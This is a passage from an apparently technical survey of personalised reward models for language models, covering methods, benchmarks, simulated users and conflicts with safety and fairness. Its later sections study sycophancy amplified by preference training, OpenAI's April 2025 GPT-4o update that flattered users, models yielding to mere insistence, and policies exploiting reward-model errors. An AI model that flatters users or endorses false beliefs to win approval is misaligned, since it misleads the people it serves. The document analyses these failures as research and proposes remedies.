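Across this model and a smaller Qwen model, P-TTT was on average 3.9 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative. It was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the comparisons in the prompt, because the model no longer has to process them with every new response. All the users were simulated, and the first two datasets had the same types of user in training and testing. P-TTT still needs to be tested with real annotators, since MRM's gains shrank to about 1 point with them.

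### Text compared with vectors

Neither text nor numerical representations consistently need less data. With four comparisons from each simulated user, MRM's personal weights were far more accurate than PLUS's summaries. On PersonalRewardBench, a prompted judge with a SynthesizeMe persona and examples did better than VPL on Chatbot Arena but worse on PRISM. Text has a clearer advantage when a developer has no training data from other users, because a language model can use a persona without further training. A person can also state a criterion without making any comparisons. The content of the text also affects accuracy. On PRISM, a 70-billion-parameter judge was 57.8% accurate when given selected past comparisons and 53.9% accurate when given demographic details.

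Text is easier to read than learned weights, but it may be wrong or too general. PRISM participants wrote down what they wanted from a language model before using one. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare these statements with the personas that a 70-billion-parameter model inferred from people's choices. It judged 56% of the pairs a strong match, compared with 46–47% when the persona belonged to somebody else. Much of the personas' content therefore seems to apply to almost anyone. Learned weights are harder to check this way because they have no fixed meaning.

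A person can correct a text description of their preferences by editing it. The RPR results are good evidence that an edit can work. Every prompt appears with two opposing contexts, so an accuracy of 98.5% means that replacing one criterion with its opposite nearly always reversed the fine-tuned model's ranking. The test of bad-response instructions shows that an edit may have little effect on other models. Nam and colleagues list user control among the benefits of readable summaries on their project page, *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)*, but the RPR experiments did not involve people correcting their own profiles. The natural way to correct a vector or P-TTT's temporary weights is to supply new comparisons or change old ones, which is slower than editing text if the person already knows what is wrong.

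Text also exposes more personal information to anyone who can see the prompt. P-GenRM's analysis of the PRISM user records a repeated interest in free will and moral responsibility. SynthesizeMe includes past conversations in the prompt as examples, and P-GenRM uses the histories of similar users to score responses for another user. P-TTT can leave past comparisons out of the prompt when it scores new responses, with almost no loss of accuracy.

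However, anyone with a person's vector and the reward model could score opposing answers on a sensitive topic and see which one the person is likely to prefer. The better a vector predicts someone's choices, the more it would reveal. The experiments on these methods measured accuracy but not how much an outsider could recover, so they don't establish that vectors are safer to store.

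## Turning a personal reward into personal answers, and measuring the result

A personalised reward model only scores existing answers. It may correctly predict that a beginner who asks how to sharpen a knife will prefer a long explanation, but the beginner benefits only if the language model writes one. A developer can use the reward model's scores to choose among several sampled answers, to train one policy that receives a description of the person, or to train a small set of extra weights for each person.

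### Three ways to use a personal reward

Best-of-$N$ sampling personalises answers without changing the policy. The policy writes $N$ answers, the person's reward model scores them, and the person sees the highest-scoring one. If the policy writes a long explanation 10% of the time, 16 samples will include at least one 81% of the time. New information about the person takes effect with the next answer. But each answer requires $N$ generations, and the method can't find an answer that the policy hardly ever writes. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* describes best-of-$N$ as too slow for personalised text generation.

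The second method trains a single policy $\pi(y\mid x,u)$ on everyone's rewards:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{u,x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,u)}\big[r(x,y,u)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,u)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $u$ is the person's vector or text profile. One training run serves everybody, and each answer requires one generation. However, the policy must learn to use $u$, and, as with VPL, the developer must put people's rewards on a common scale.

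The third method trains an adapter, a small set of weights added to a fixed model, for each person. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) consider it impractical to store even a compact, low-rank adapter for every user. Training may be a bigger obstacle than storage. A rank-8 adapter for all the weight matrices in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about 21 million parameters and takes up 42 megabytes, so a million of them would need 42 terabytes. Running reinforcement learning a million times, and again as people's preferences change, would be much harder to afford.

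All three methods can exploit errors in the reward. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will then be 1.77 too high on average, and with 100 answers it will be 2.51 too high. Best-of-$N$ at least limits the KL divergence from the original policy to $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, or 1.84 for 16 samples. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit and relies on the KL penalty.

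Cai and colleagues warn that personalisation can make this problem worse, because a personal reward is based on limited and possibly narrow feedback. Separate adapters seem most at risk, since each learns from one person's reward. Errors specific to individuals may partly cancel out in a shared policy.

| Method | Policy training | Cost per answer | Risk from reward errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
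| Best-of-$N$ | None | $N$ generations and scores | Grows with $N$, but has a limit |
| Shared policy that receives $u$ | One run for everyone | One generation | Depends on the KL weight |
| Adapter for each person | One run per person | One generation, plus loading the adapter | Depends on the KL weight and one person's data |

### Combining preference with task success

An agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps, has to both complete the task and suit the user. In *From Correctness to Preference*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of planning a day in Tokyo, where one user might want museums and another anime. Their policy receives the user's profile and relevant skills from a memory of earlier tasks. It attempts each request several times, and each attempt earns a reward $R_i$ for task quality and a reward $P_i$ for matching the user's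 preferences.

Their training method, PARPO, turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better an attempt was than a baseline, and then adds the two:

$$A_i=w_{\text{task}}\,\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R}+w_{\text{pers}}\,\frac{P_i-b_u}{s_u},\qquad b_u=\max(\bar P,\;m_u-\gamma s_u)$$

$\bar R$ and $\bar P$ are averages over the attempts at this request, and $s_R$ is the standard deviation of their task rewards. The running mean $m_u$ and standard deviation $s_u$ describe the preference rewards for this user's requests so far in training. The weights $w$ set the importance of each part, and $\gamma$ sets a margin.

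Suppose the user likes anime, $m_u=0.5$, $s_u=0.2$, and $\gamma$ and both weights are 1. Four attempts might score as follows:

| Plan | Task reward | Preference reward | Total advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anime route that works | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Museum route that works | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Anime route with closed shops | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Museum route with closed museums | 0.5 | 0.3 | −2 |

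Training makes the first plan more probable and the last one less probable. The two middle plans tie because a good match with the user's taste can offset a failed task. If the plan must work, a developer would need to give the task a much higher weight or make task success a separate requirement.

Dividing by $s_u$ stops users with widely varying rewards from dominating, but also magnifies noise for users whose rewards barely vary. The baseline compares attempts with the user's history. If all four preference rewards were near 0.1, the baseline would be 0.3, and every attempt would count as poor. Zhang, Li and colleagues say the baseline protects against drifting too far above the user's usual level, but the maximum in the formula prevents it from falling too far below.

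On ETAPP, a benchmark for personal-assistant agents, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.771 with the full system and 0.741 with the best existing method. Removing the memory lowered its score to 0.701. With separate advantages but no user-specific baseline, it scored 0.725, so separating the rewards by itself added little to the 0.723 from ordinary group relative policy optimisation.

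The learned personal reward model added only about 0.01 to the score, because a language model also judged how well each attempt suited the user. Removing the whole reward model gave a score of 0.760. Removing only the part that represents the user's own interests, and keeping the part that represents conformity with what is popular, gave a lower score of 0.719, so an incomplete personal reward may be worse than none.

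Most of these scores came from language-model judges. In a blinded test on 20 tasks, 15 human experts also preferred PARPO's answers to those of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the best existing method. The experts judged how well answers suited someone described in a profile, so the test does not show that users themselves would be more satisfied.

### Why better rankings may not produce better answers

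Researchers usually evaluate a personal reward model on held-out comparisons, which show whether it ranks two existing answers as the person did. In best-of-$N$, the reward model must instead choose among the 16 answers from one policy. These may all be long explanations, so a reward model that reliably separates long answers from short ones could still choose almost at random. Reinforcement learning also produces new kinds of answers that nobody has tested the reward model on.

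*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* examines this mismatch in reward-guided decoding, a cheaper alternative to best-of-$N$. At each step, the method considers the policy's most probable next tokens and picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\,r(v\mid x,y_{<t},u)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $\lambda$ is the weight on the reward. The reward model therefore has to score unfinished answers, although it learned from complete ones. The study measures how often this combined score, added up over all the tokens, ranks the person's chosen response first. These are the results on Reddit summaries with a policy of 1.7 billion parameters:

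| Reward | Accuracy of reward model alone | Accuracy of combined score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network for each person | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| One shared reward | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| No reward | not applicable | 64.6% |

Only LoRe did better than the policy used without a reward. Across three policy sizes, the rank correlation between the two kinds of accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 means that both put the methods in the same order. That estimate is imprecise because there were only eight methods, but the fall from 76.8% to 55.1% shows that a seemingly accurate reward model can guide decoding very badly. Best-of-$N$ would avoid this particular failure because it scores complete answers.

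The same study introduces Pref-LaMP, which compares generated titles for research papers with the titles their authors wrote. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 percentage points led to titles of almost the same quality. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, putting relevant examples of the author's preferences in the prompt worked better than every reward method. At 7 billion parameters, the advantage was about 3 points on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words.

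Part of this result may arise because the two titles in each Pref-LaMP pair belong to different papers. A reward model may therefore be able to tell them apart by subject without learning the author's style. A good title also scores low on word overlap if its wording differs from the original's.

A reward model's accuracy still matters when it is very low. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of privacy decisions by language-model agents, used untrained models as reward models. These models ranked only 43% to 52% of pairs correctly, and using one as the reward made the policy worse. The same model became the study's strongest source of reward when it was given people's annotations for each prompt. A developer can use held-out accuracy to reject a reward model that is close to guessing, but should compare the remaining candidates by the answers of the policies trained with them.

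### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark meant to predict the quality of those answers. Its questions come from LaMP-QA, where each has a rubric of about five points the asker wants covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen answer with the rubric in its prompt and the rejected answer with instructions to avoid the rubric. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs on arts, lifestyle and society, each for a different user. The similarly named PersonalRewardBench, by Ryan and colleagues, consists of real users' comparisons.

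Human annotators gave the chosen answers 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for following the rubric, and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. Ma and colleagues conclude that the answers differ only in personal fit. But the annotators also rated the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness, so a reward model could get some pairs right by recognising the generally better answer.

The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in 72.4% of arts pairs, 75.9% of lifestyle pairs and 75.5% of society pairs without any information about the user. These scores therefore measure how often a general idea of quality matches the rubric, and are weak evidence of how well reward models personalise. When Gemini also received the rubric and the user's profile, its accuracy rose to 97.8–99.1%.

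Inferring what the user wants seems to be the hard part. Adding a raw profile to the prompts of general reward models lowered their accuracy. Training another model to predict the rubric from the profile recovered the loss and often raised accuracy above the level without a profile. Unlike RPR, the benchmark never presents the same two answers with opposite preferences.

To test whether accuracy predicts better answers, Ma and colleagues used six reward models with a small Qwen policy. A larger Qwen model judged how well the resulting answers satisfied the rubrics, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original policy averaged 0.136. The table averages the three subjects:

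| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best of 16 | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Spearman's rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy on the new benchmark and their results on the tests of generated answers was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations for the two parts of PersonalRewardBench were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14. But a random ordering of six models would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The least accurate reward model came second on both tests of generated answers. Without it, the new benchmark's correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90.

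Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor and cite narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy. The intervals are narrow because there are many questions, and they don't show that the relationship would hold for other models. Testing that would take many more than the six reward models tested.

The table is better evidence about exploitation. Best-of-16 improved on the original policy with every reward model. PPO, run with no KL penalty, produced both the largest gains and the worst results. With four of the six reward models, PPO training left the policy below its starting score in at least one subject. With Skywork 8B, the score rose from 0.148 to 0.361 on lifestyle questions but fell from 0.138 to 0.022 on society questions. Unstable training could explain some of these drops, but a developer who isn't sure of a reward model has good reason to try best-of-$N$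 first.

### Real people and simulated users

PRISM records the own preferences of 1,500 participants from 75 countries, so researchers can use it to test whether a person's earlier choices help predict later ones. On this dataset, personalisation has improved predictions little or not at all. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* reports that a shared reward predicted 77.9% of choices, more than four personalised methods: PReF (74.3%), PAL (70.7%), VPL (68.4%) and LoRe (66.0%). Another shared reward, which averaged its score over all the tokens of a response, predicted 62.1%. The gap between the two shared rewards was larger than the better one's lead over any of the personalised methods.

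PRISM has little data on each person. New users in these tests had supplied an average of 14.5 comparisons, which had to be split between fitting and testing. They were also English-speaking crowdworkers, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note the limited coverage of the Global South in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*. Recorded choices also can't show whether someone would like a newly written answer. To find that out, researchers have to ask people to judge new answers, as Shenfeld and colleagues did to test PReF.

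People may differ more in which models they prefer than PRISM's comparisons show. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked language models separately for each user. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings, another way to score wins and losses. This large gap suggests that the individual rankings are fragile. Each user's ranking also rests on far fewer votes than the overall one, and noise would lower the correlation even if everyone had the same taste.

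Simulated users avoid the shortage of data. Zollo and colleagues collected 10,402 prompts with eight good answers each, and built each user's reward as a weighted sum of ten existing reward models. They drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the weight is spread. At 0.05, the value in their main experiments, the squares of a user's weights add up to 0.70 on average, as they would for a user with only two nonzero weights, about 0.82 and 0.18. Many simulated users are therefore nearly copies of one reward model, which probably makes it easier to learn about one user from others than it would be with real people.

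The simulated users disagree with one another more than language models told to imitate personas do. One answer won a majority of their votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% for the personas. Their answers to opinion surveys also resembled those of the US population, with a score of 0.839 out of 1. But a simulated population can match the overall split on every question without containing anyone whose combination of opinions is realistic. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users accurately represent human behaviour.

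With simulated users, researchers know each user's true reward and can score any new answer with it. They can check whether an algorithm recovers the known preferences, how many comparisons it needs, and whether it then produces better answers. The result can still depend on how the users were built. PReF and LoRe, for example, assume the same kind of weighted sum that generates PersonalLLM's users.

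A higher reward from a simulated user isn't always due to personalisation. Zollo and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B examples of answers that each user had liked or disliked. Even disliked answers labelled as liked improved its responses, probably because stronger models had written them. A fair test would also try examples from a different user, which are just as well written but reflect the wrong preferences.

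### Reasons, strength and the public good

Even a large set of real comparisons leaves out much of what people want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a choice between two answers does not show the reason for it, how strong the preference is, or whether it expresses personal taste or a view of the public good. People also cannot use it to ask for something that neither answer contains.

A user's reason for a preference affects how that preference should carry over to other prompts. Two beginners may both choose the long answer about knives, one because it explains the equipment and the other because it sounds friendly. When they ask for a good local restaurant, the first may be happy with one line, while the second still wants a warm tone. The strength of each preference matters when preferences conflict. A user who slightly prefers long answers but can't follow unexplained jargon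 would gladly give up length for clarity, but a record of two choices would not show which preference is stronger.

How a developer can use a person's choice between answers depends on whether that person was choosing for themselves or for everyone. Suppose someone wants blunt medical information but thinks an assistant should add a warning for most people. If they choose the answer with the warning for others' sake, a personal reward model will learn to favour warnings they don't want. If they choose the blunt answer, a developer setting a default for everyone will misread their view of what most people should get. Asking "Which would you want?" and "Which should be the default?" separately would avoid the confusion.

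Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what PRISM's participants wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of people, but some meant sourced claims, some meant expert consensus, and others meant a willingness to state unpopular views. About 15% mentioned human-like behaviour. Of these, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. Many people also distinguished between what a system should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction that a single comparison cannot record.

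People's choices can also conflict with what they say they want. In a sample of 50 PRISM conversations, 12 contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the response with the most mistakes. The sample is small, but it shows why a reward model that predicts choices perfectly could still fail someone who values accuracy.

The written statements averaged 40 words, and people may have left out things they took for granted. Two human coders agreed only moderately on which values the statements expressed. Statements are most useful alongside comparisons, where they can help explain why someone chose an answer and show when that choice goes against their stated aims.

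### Memory, custom instructions and personality settings

An assistant can adapt to a user without a personalised reward model. Custom instructions are text that the user writes once and the software adds to later prompts. A memory feature can also add facts or preferences from earlier conversations, and a personality setting can add an instruction about tone. The model can follow this text because its general training taught it to follow instructions, so its weights can be the same for everyone. The Pref-LaMP results suggest that adding well-chosen text to the prompt can even work better than a personal reward.

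A product's settings don't reveal how the company trained the model. A personality option could add a sentence to the prompt or switch to a separately trained policy, and a company could use ratings to improve a shared reward without learning a separate one for each person. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, developers had not yet applied pluralistic alignment to broadly available models by mid-2026, but companies also disclose little about how they align their models. To show whether a product uses personalised reward training, a company would have to disclose whether its reward model receives information about the individual user and whether that user's feedback changes how the reward model scores answers for them.

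## When serving preferences conflicts with safety or fairness

Training an assistant on each user's feedback can make it worse even when users prefer the new answers. Some people prefer an answer that would harm them or somebody else, and some prefer an answer that matches their views over an accurate one. Even when nobody wants anything harmful or false, personalisation may work well for one person and hardly at all for another. These conflicts arise in training in different ways, so fixing one may leave the others unchanged.

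### When a person prefers a harmful answer

The training objective for a personalised policy includes the user's own reward but no term for other people's interests. Suppose a user asks how to get into a former partner's email account. If 95% of annotators prefer a refusal to an explanation, a shared reward scores the refusal higher by $\ln 19$, or 2.94. This user keeps choosing explanations, so their personal reward scores the explanation higher by, say, 2. With a KL weight of 1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the shared policy gives the explanation 5% of the time and the personal policy gives it 88% of the time. Collecting more of this user's choices would not fix the problem, because the personal reward already describes their preferences correctly.

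Safety can also fall when no user wants anything harmful. A reward model that developers fine-tune on comparisons about style may lose some of its earlier ability to recognise a dangerous answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, looked for this side effect in a comparison of eight methods, all based on Llama-2-7B. They used PersonalLLM, P-SOUPS and the choices of the five most active annotators of Reddit summaries. P-SOUPS has simulated users with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. These are the accuracies with the largest training sets, of 35,000 to 100,000 comparisons:

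| Method | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries | P-SOUPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing reward model, no fine-tuning | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| One shared reward | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| User's ID in the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Similar past comparisons in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| Group preference optimisation | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Separate reward model for each person | 86% | 62% | 80% |
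| Shared model with a learned vector for each person | 88% | 68% | 86% |

Group preference optimisation trains a small extra network to infer preferences from a few examples. The best method beat the shared reward by 37 percentage points on P-SOUPS, where every pair had at least one user who disagreed with the others. The gap was only 4 points on the Reddit summaries, where 49% of pairs had such a user.

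To measure the loss of safety, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model that already had safety training and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench:

| Reward model | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries | P-SOUPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| One shared reward | 83% | 87% | 70% |
| User's ID in the prompt | 83% | 93% | 70% |
| Separate reward model for each person | 88% | 93% | 82% |

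According to the abstract, personalisation can cause up to 20% "safety misalignment", but these figures don't show that personalisation was the cause. The shared reward lost 22 points on P-SOUPS, more than twice as much as the separate personal models, and was less safe on all three datasets. The model with user IDs also lost 22 points, but it had learned nothing about individual preferences on P-SOUPS. A more likely cause is fine-tuning on data that teach little about safety, perhaps made worse by contradictory labels. Reasoning accuracy on P-SOUPS also fell further for the shared reward, from 84% to 58%, than for the personal models, which fell to 77%.

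Mixing safety comparisons into the training data might prevent this kind of forgetting. But a personal reward could still learn that the user in the email example wants the explanation, and the experiment did not test users like that.

### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it from annotators' choices through the reward to the policy. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree with it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the average over the answers that correct the user. The exact solution to the RLHF objective agrees with the user in a share of answers equal to

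$$p'=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when $m_1>m_0$, provided the reference policy gives both kinds of answer. Suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, and annotators choose an agreeing answer over a correction in 62% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing then earns about 0.5 more reward than correcting. Training amplifies the annotators' bias, raising agreement from 20% to 40% with a KL weight of 0.5 and to 97% with a weight of 0.1.

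The condition compares averages of $e^{r/\beta}$, not average rewards, so a few very high-scoring answers can matter more than all the others. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 2. Agreeing answers then have a lower average reward, 0.2. A KL weight of 1 leaves agreement at about 20%, but a weight of 0.5 raises it to 37%, an increase that a developer would miss by checking only the average rewards.

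Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistake, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and corrections did on the rest. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ sampling made answers more sycophantic on the first group of prompts and less sycophantic on the second. This supports the theory well, because the researchers had measured the gap on answers from a different model. The overall effect of training depends on the balance between the two groups. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its supervised version.

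Personal feedback could increase sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more of it when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, because someone with a false belief may prefer an answer that confirms it. Suppose people who hold the belief choose agreement 80% of the time and everyone else does so 30% of the time. If one in ten independent annotators holds it, 35% of choices favour agreement, so the reward favours correction. If the only judges are the people who hold the belief and wrote the prompts, 80% of choices favour agreement. A product that learns from each user's ratings also relies on prompt writers as judges. The researchers did not test this conjecture. A personal reward could also learn that a particular user likes being corrected.

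### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. This multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy makes the result equal to $m_0$:

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

If agreeing answers all score 0.5 higher than corrections, the penalty is 0.5 and the agreement rate returns to 20%. Every agreeing answer loses the same amount, so training still favours the clearer or more helpful answers within each group. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF solution among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference policy.

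The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove existing sycophancy. Training also needs to identify which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it, and the policy may learn to exploit mistakes in that detection. In practice a developer would probably use one penalty for all such prompts, since calculating a separate one for each would take much more computation. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ by subtracting a similar signal from the reward. Experiments have yet to measure whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

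### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

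The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but OpenAI only partly blamed this for the sycophancy. Its early assessment was that several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. Together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought it had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. In a shorter account earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

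Adding one reward can reverse a preference in this way even if the other rewards stay the same. OpenAI's account gives no weights, but suppose the primary reward scores an agreeing answer 1 point below a correction and the ratings score it 2 points above. The correction leads by 0.4 points if the ratings have 20% of the total weight, but the agreeing answer leads by 0.2 if they have 40%.

OpenAI's usual checks did not prevent the release. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. This is strong evidence that users' approval alone can't show whether an update is good for them. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up reward, because OpenAI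 did not publish a comparison of the update with and without it.

The ratings shaped a single model that everyone used, so the update was not personalised reward training either. OpenAI proposed more personalisation as part of the remedy, including a choice of default personalities, arguing that one default cannot suit 500 million weekly users. That would help users who dislike flattery, but those who enjoy it could choose it again.

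### Unequal benefits

A method that learns from many people usually minimises their average loss, so someone with unusual preferences has little influence on the parts of the model that everyone shares. The model's estimate for a new user also tends to start from typical preferences. Suppose most people's weight on some quality is 1, a new user's is −1, and the starting value counts as much as 20 of the user's comparisons. After ten comparisons, the estimate is $(20\times1+10\times(-1))/30$, or 0.33, which still has the wrong sign. It becomes negative only after more than 20 comparisons, while the estimate for a typical user is right from the start.

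Dong and colleagues reported accuracy separately for eight simulated PersonalLLM users. One of them agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs.

| Method | Average of the other seven | Lowest of the other seven | Minority user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared reward | 77% | 58% | 35% |
| VPL | 77% | 58% | 35% |
| Group preference optimisation | 71% | 46% | 81% |
| Separate reward model for each person | 82% | 73% | 71% |
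| Shared model with learned user vectors | 88% | 83% | 57% |

The model with learned vectors had the highest average accuracy but did much worse for the minority user than a separate reward model. Part of its loss ignores the user's identity, which may bias its predictions towards the majority. Group preference optimisation served the minority user best but did worse than guessing for two others. VPL matched the shared reward for all eight users, as it would if its latent vector had collapsed. Personalisation can therefore reduce unfairness without removing it, and average accuracy doesn't show who benefits. One minority user is too few to show which method is fairest in general. Giving more weight to badly served people, as worst-group training does for groups, might help.

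People who supply more feedback may also get better answers, though some methods need little feedback. With 30 comparisons from each new user, group preference optimisation reached 83% accuracy on PersonalLLM, close to the 85% reached by separate models trained on the full data. But the new users were simulated, and their choices were perfectly consistent.

### Limits that a personal reward cannot override

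Developers could add a shared safety reward $s(x,y)$ to each person's own reward. In the email example, the user's reward favours the explanation by 2. A safety penalty of 3 on the explanation would make the total reward favour the refusal by 1, and the policy would explain 27% of the time instead of 88%. But if a user's personal reward favoured the explanation by 5, the policy would still explain 88% of the time, so no fixed penalty can ensure that the policy usually refuses if personal rewards can be arbitrarily large.

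A constraint avoids this problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y,u)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to } s(x,y)\ge c \text{ for every answer}$$

The policy can now choose only among answers that reach the safety threshold $c$, even if the person would much prefer another. This protection depends on the safety model, and a policy trained to maximise personal reward may learn to give harmful answers that the safety model misses. Risk-averse scoring cannot replace this threshold, because it relies on disagreement between judgements and a personal reward reflects only one person's judgement.

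*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) proposes limits of this kind, which it calls "bounded personalisation". Style, tone, length and technical level can vary freely, but factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties must be the same for everyone. Sensitive or value-laden topics fall in between and need safeguards, such as letting people see and correct what the system has inferred about them. The paper does not test whether a personalised model would stay within these limits.

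Training could limit sycophancy by shaping when a model changes its answer. When a user pushes back, giving in is often more pleasant than holding firm, so ordinary preference comparisons can teach the model to give in. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that training should reward a model for revising its position only in response to new evidence or argument. A simple reward would give a point for revising after new evidence or for holding firm after mere insistence. Training would need to include both situations, because a model that saw only insistence could score perfectly by never changing its answer.

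One study tested existing models without training any. In each conversation, a user stated an opinion and then demanded agreement without adding a reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100. Annotators judged that only 18% of Claude's revisions and 11% of GPT-4o's had a principled basis, such as a new argument. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the annotators counted ambiguous revisions as giving in. About a third of the users' claims were also broadly correct, so moving towards the user was sometimes reasonable. The results still suggest that insistence alone can change a model's answer.

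A model that agrees with every user on contested questions can look pluralistic. If 60% of users support compulsory voting and 40% oppose it, the model's answers match the population perfectly, yet no user hears an opposing view. Claude did worst on the researchers' measure in conversations about relationships, where there is often no fact to appeal to. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn against training directly on their measure, because a model could learn to add empty phrases about other perspectives or refuse to change its position at all. They also acknowledge that their standard for what counts as a good reason favours cited evidence and could undervalue personal experience or oral tradition.

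### Whose judgements define safety

Setting a shared limit requires agreement on what counts as harm, but people judge harm differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026). Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

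The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. Toxicity scores were 0.035 lower after training on women's feedback than on men's. Emotional-awareness scores were 0.049 higher with feedback from liberals than from conservatives, and 0.046 higher with feedback from White people than from Black people. In each case, feedback from the group that had judged the original responses more harshly produced the better-scoring model. But GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores, so a better score means only that the responses were closer to GPT-4o-mini's standard. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it is unclear whose standard the experts shared.

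Some design choices mattered more than these group differences. The table shows how much DPO reduced toxicity when the researchers handled disagreement between raters in different ways:

| Training data | Reduction in toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

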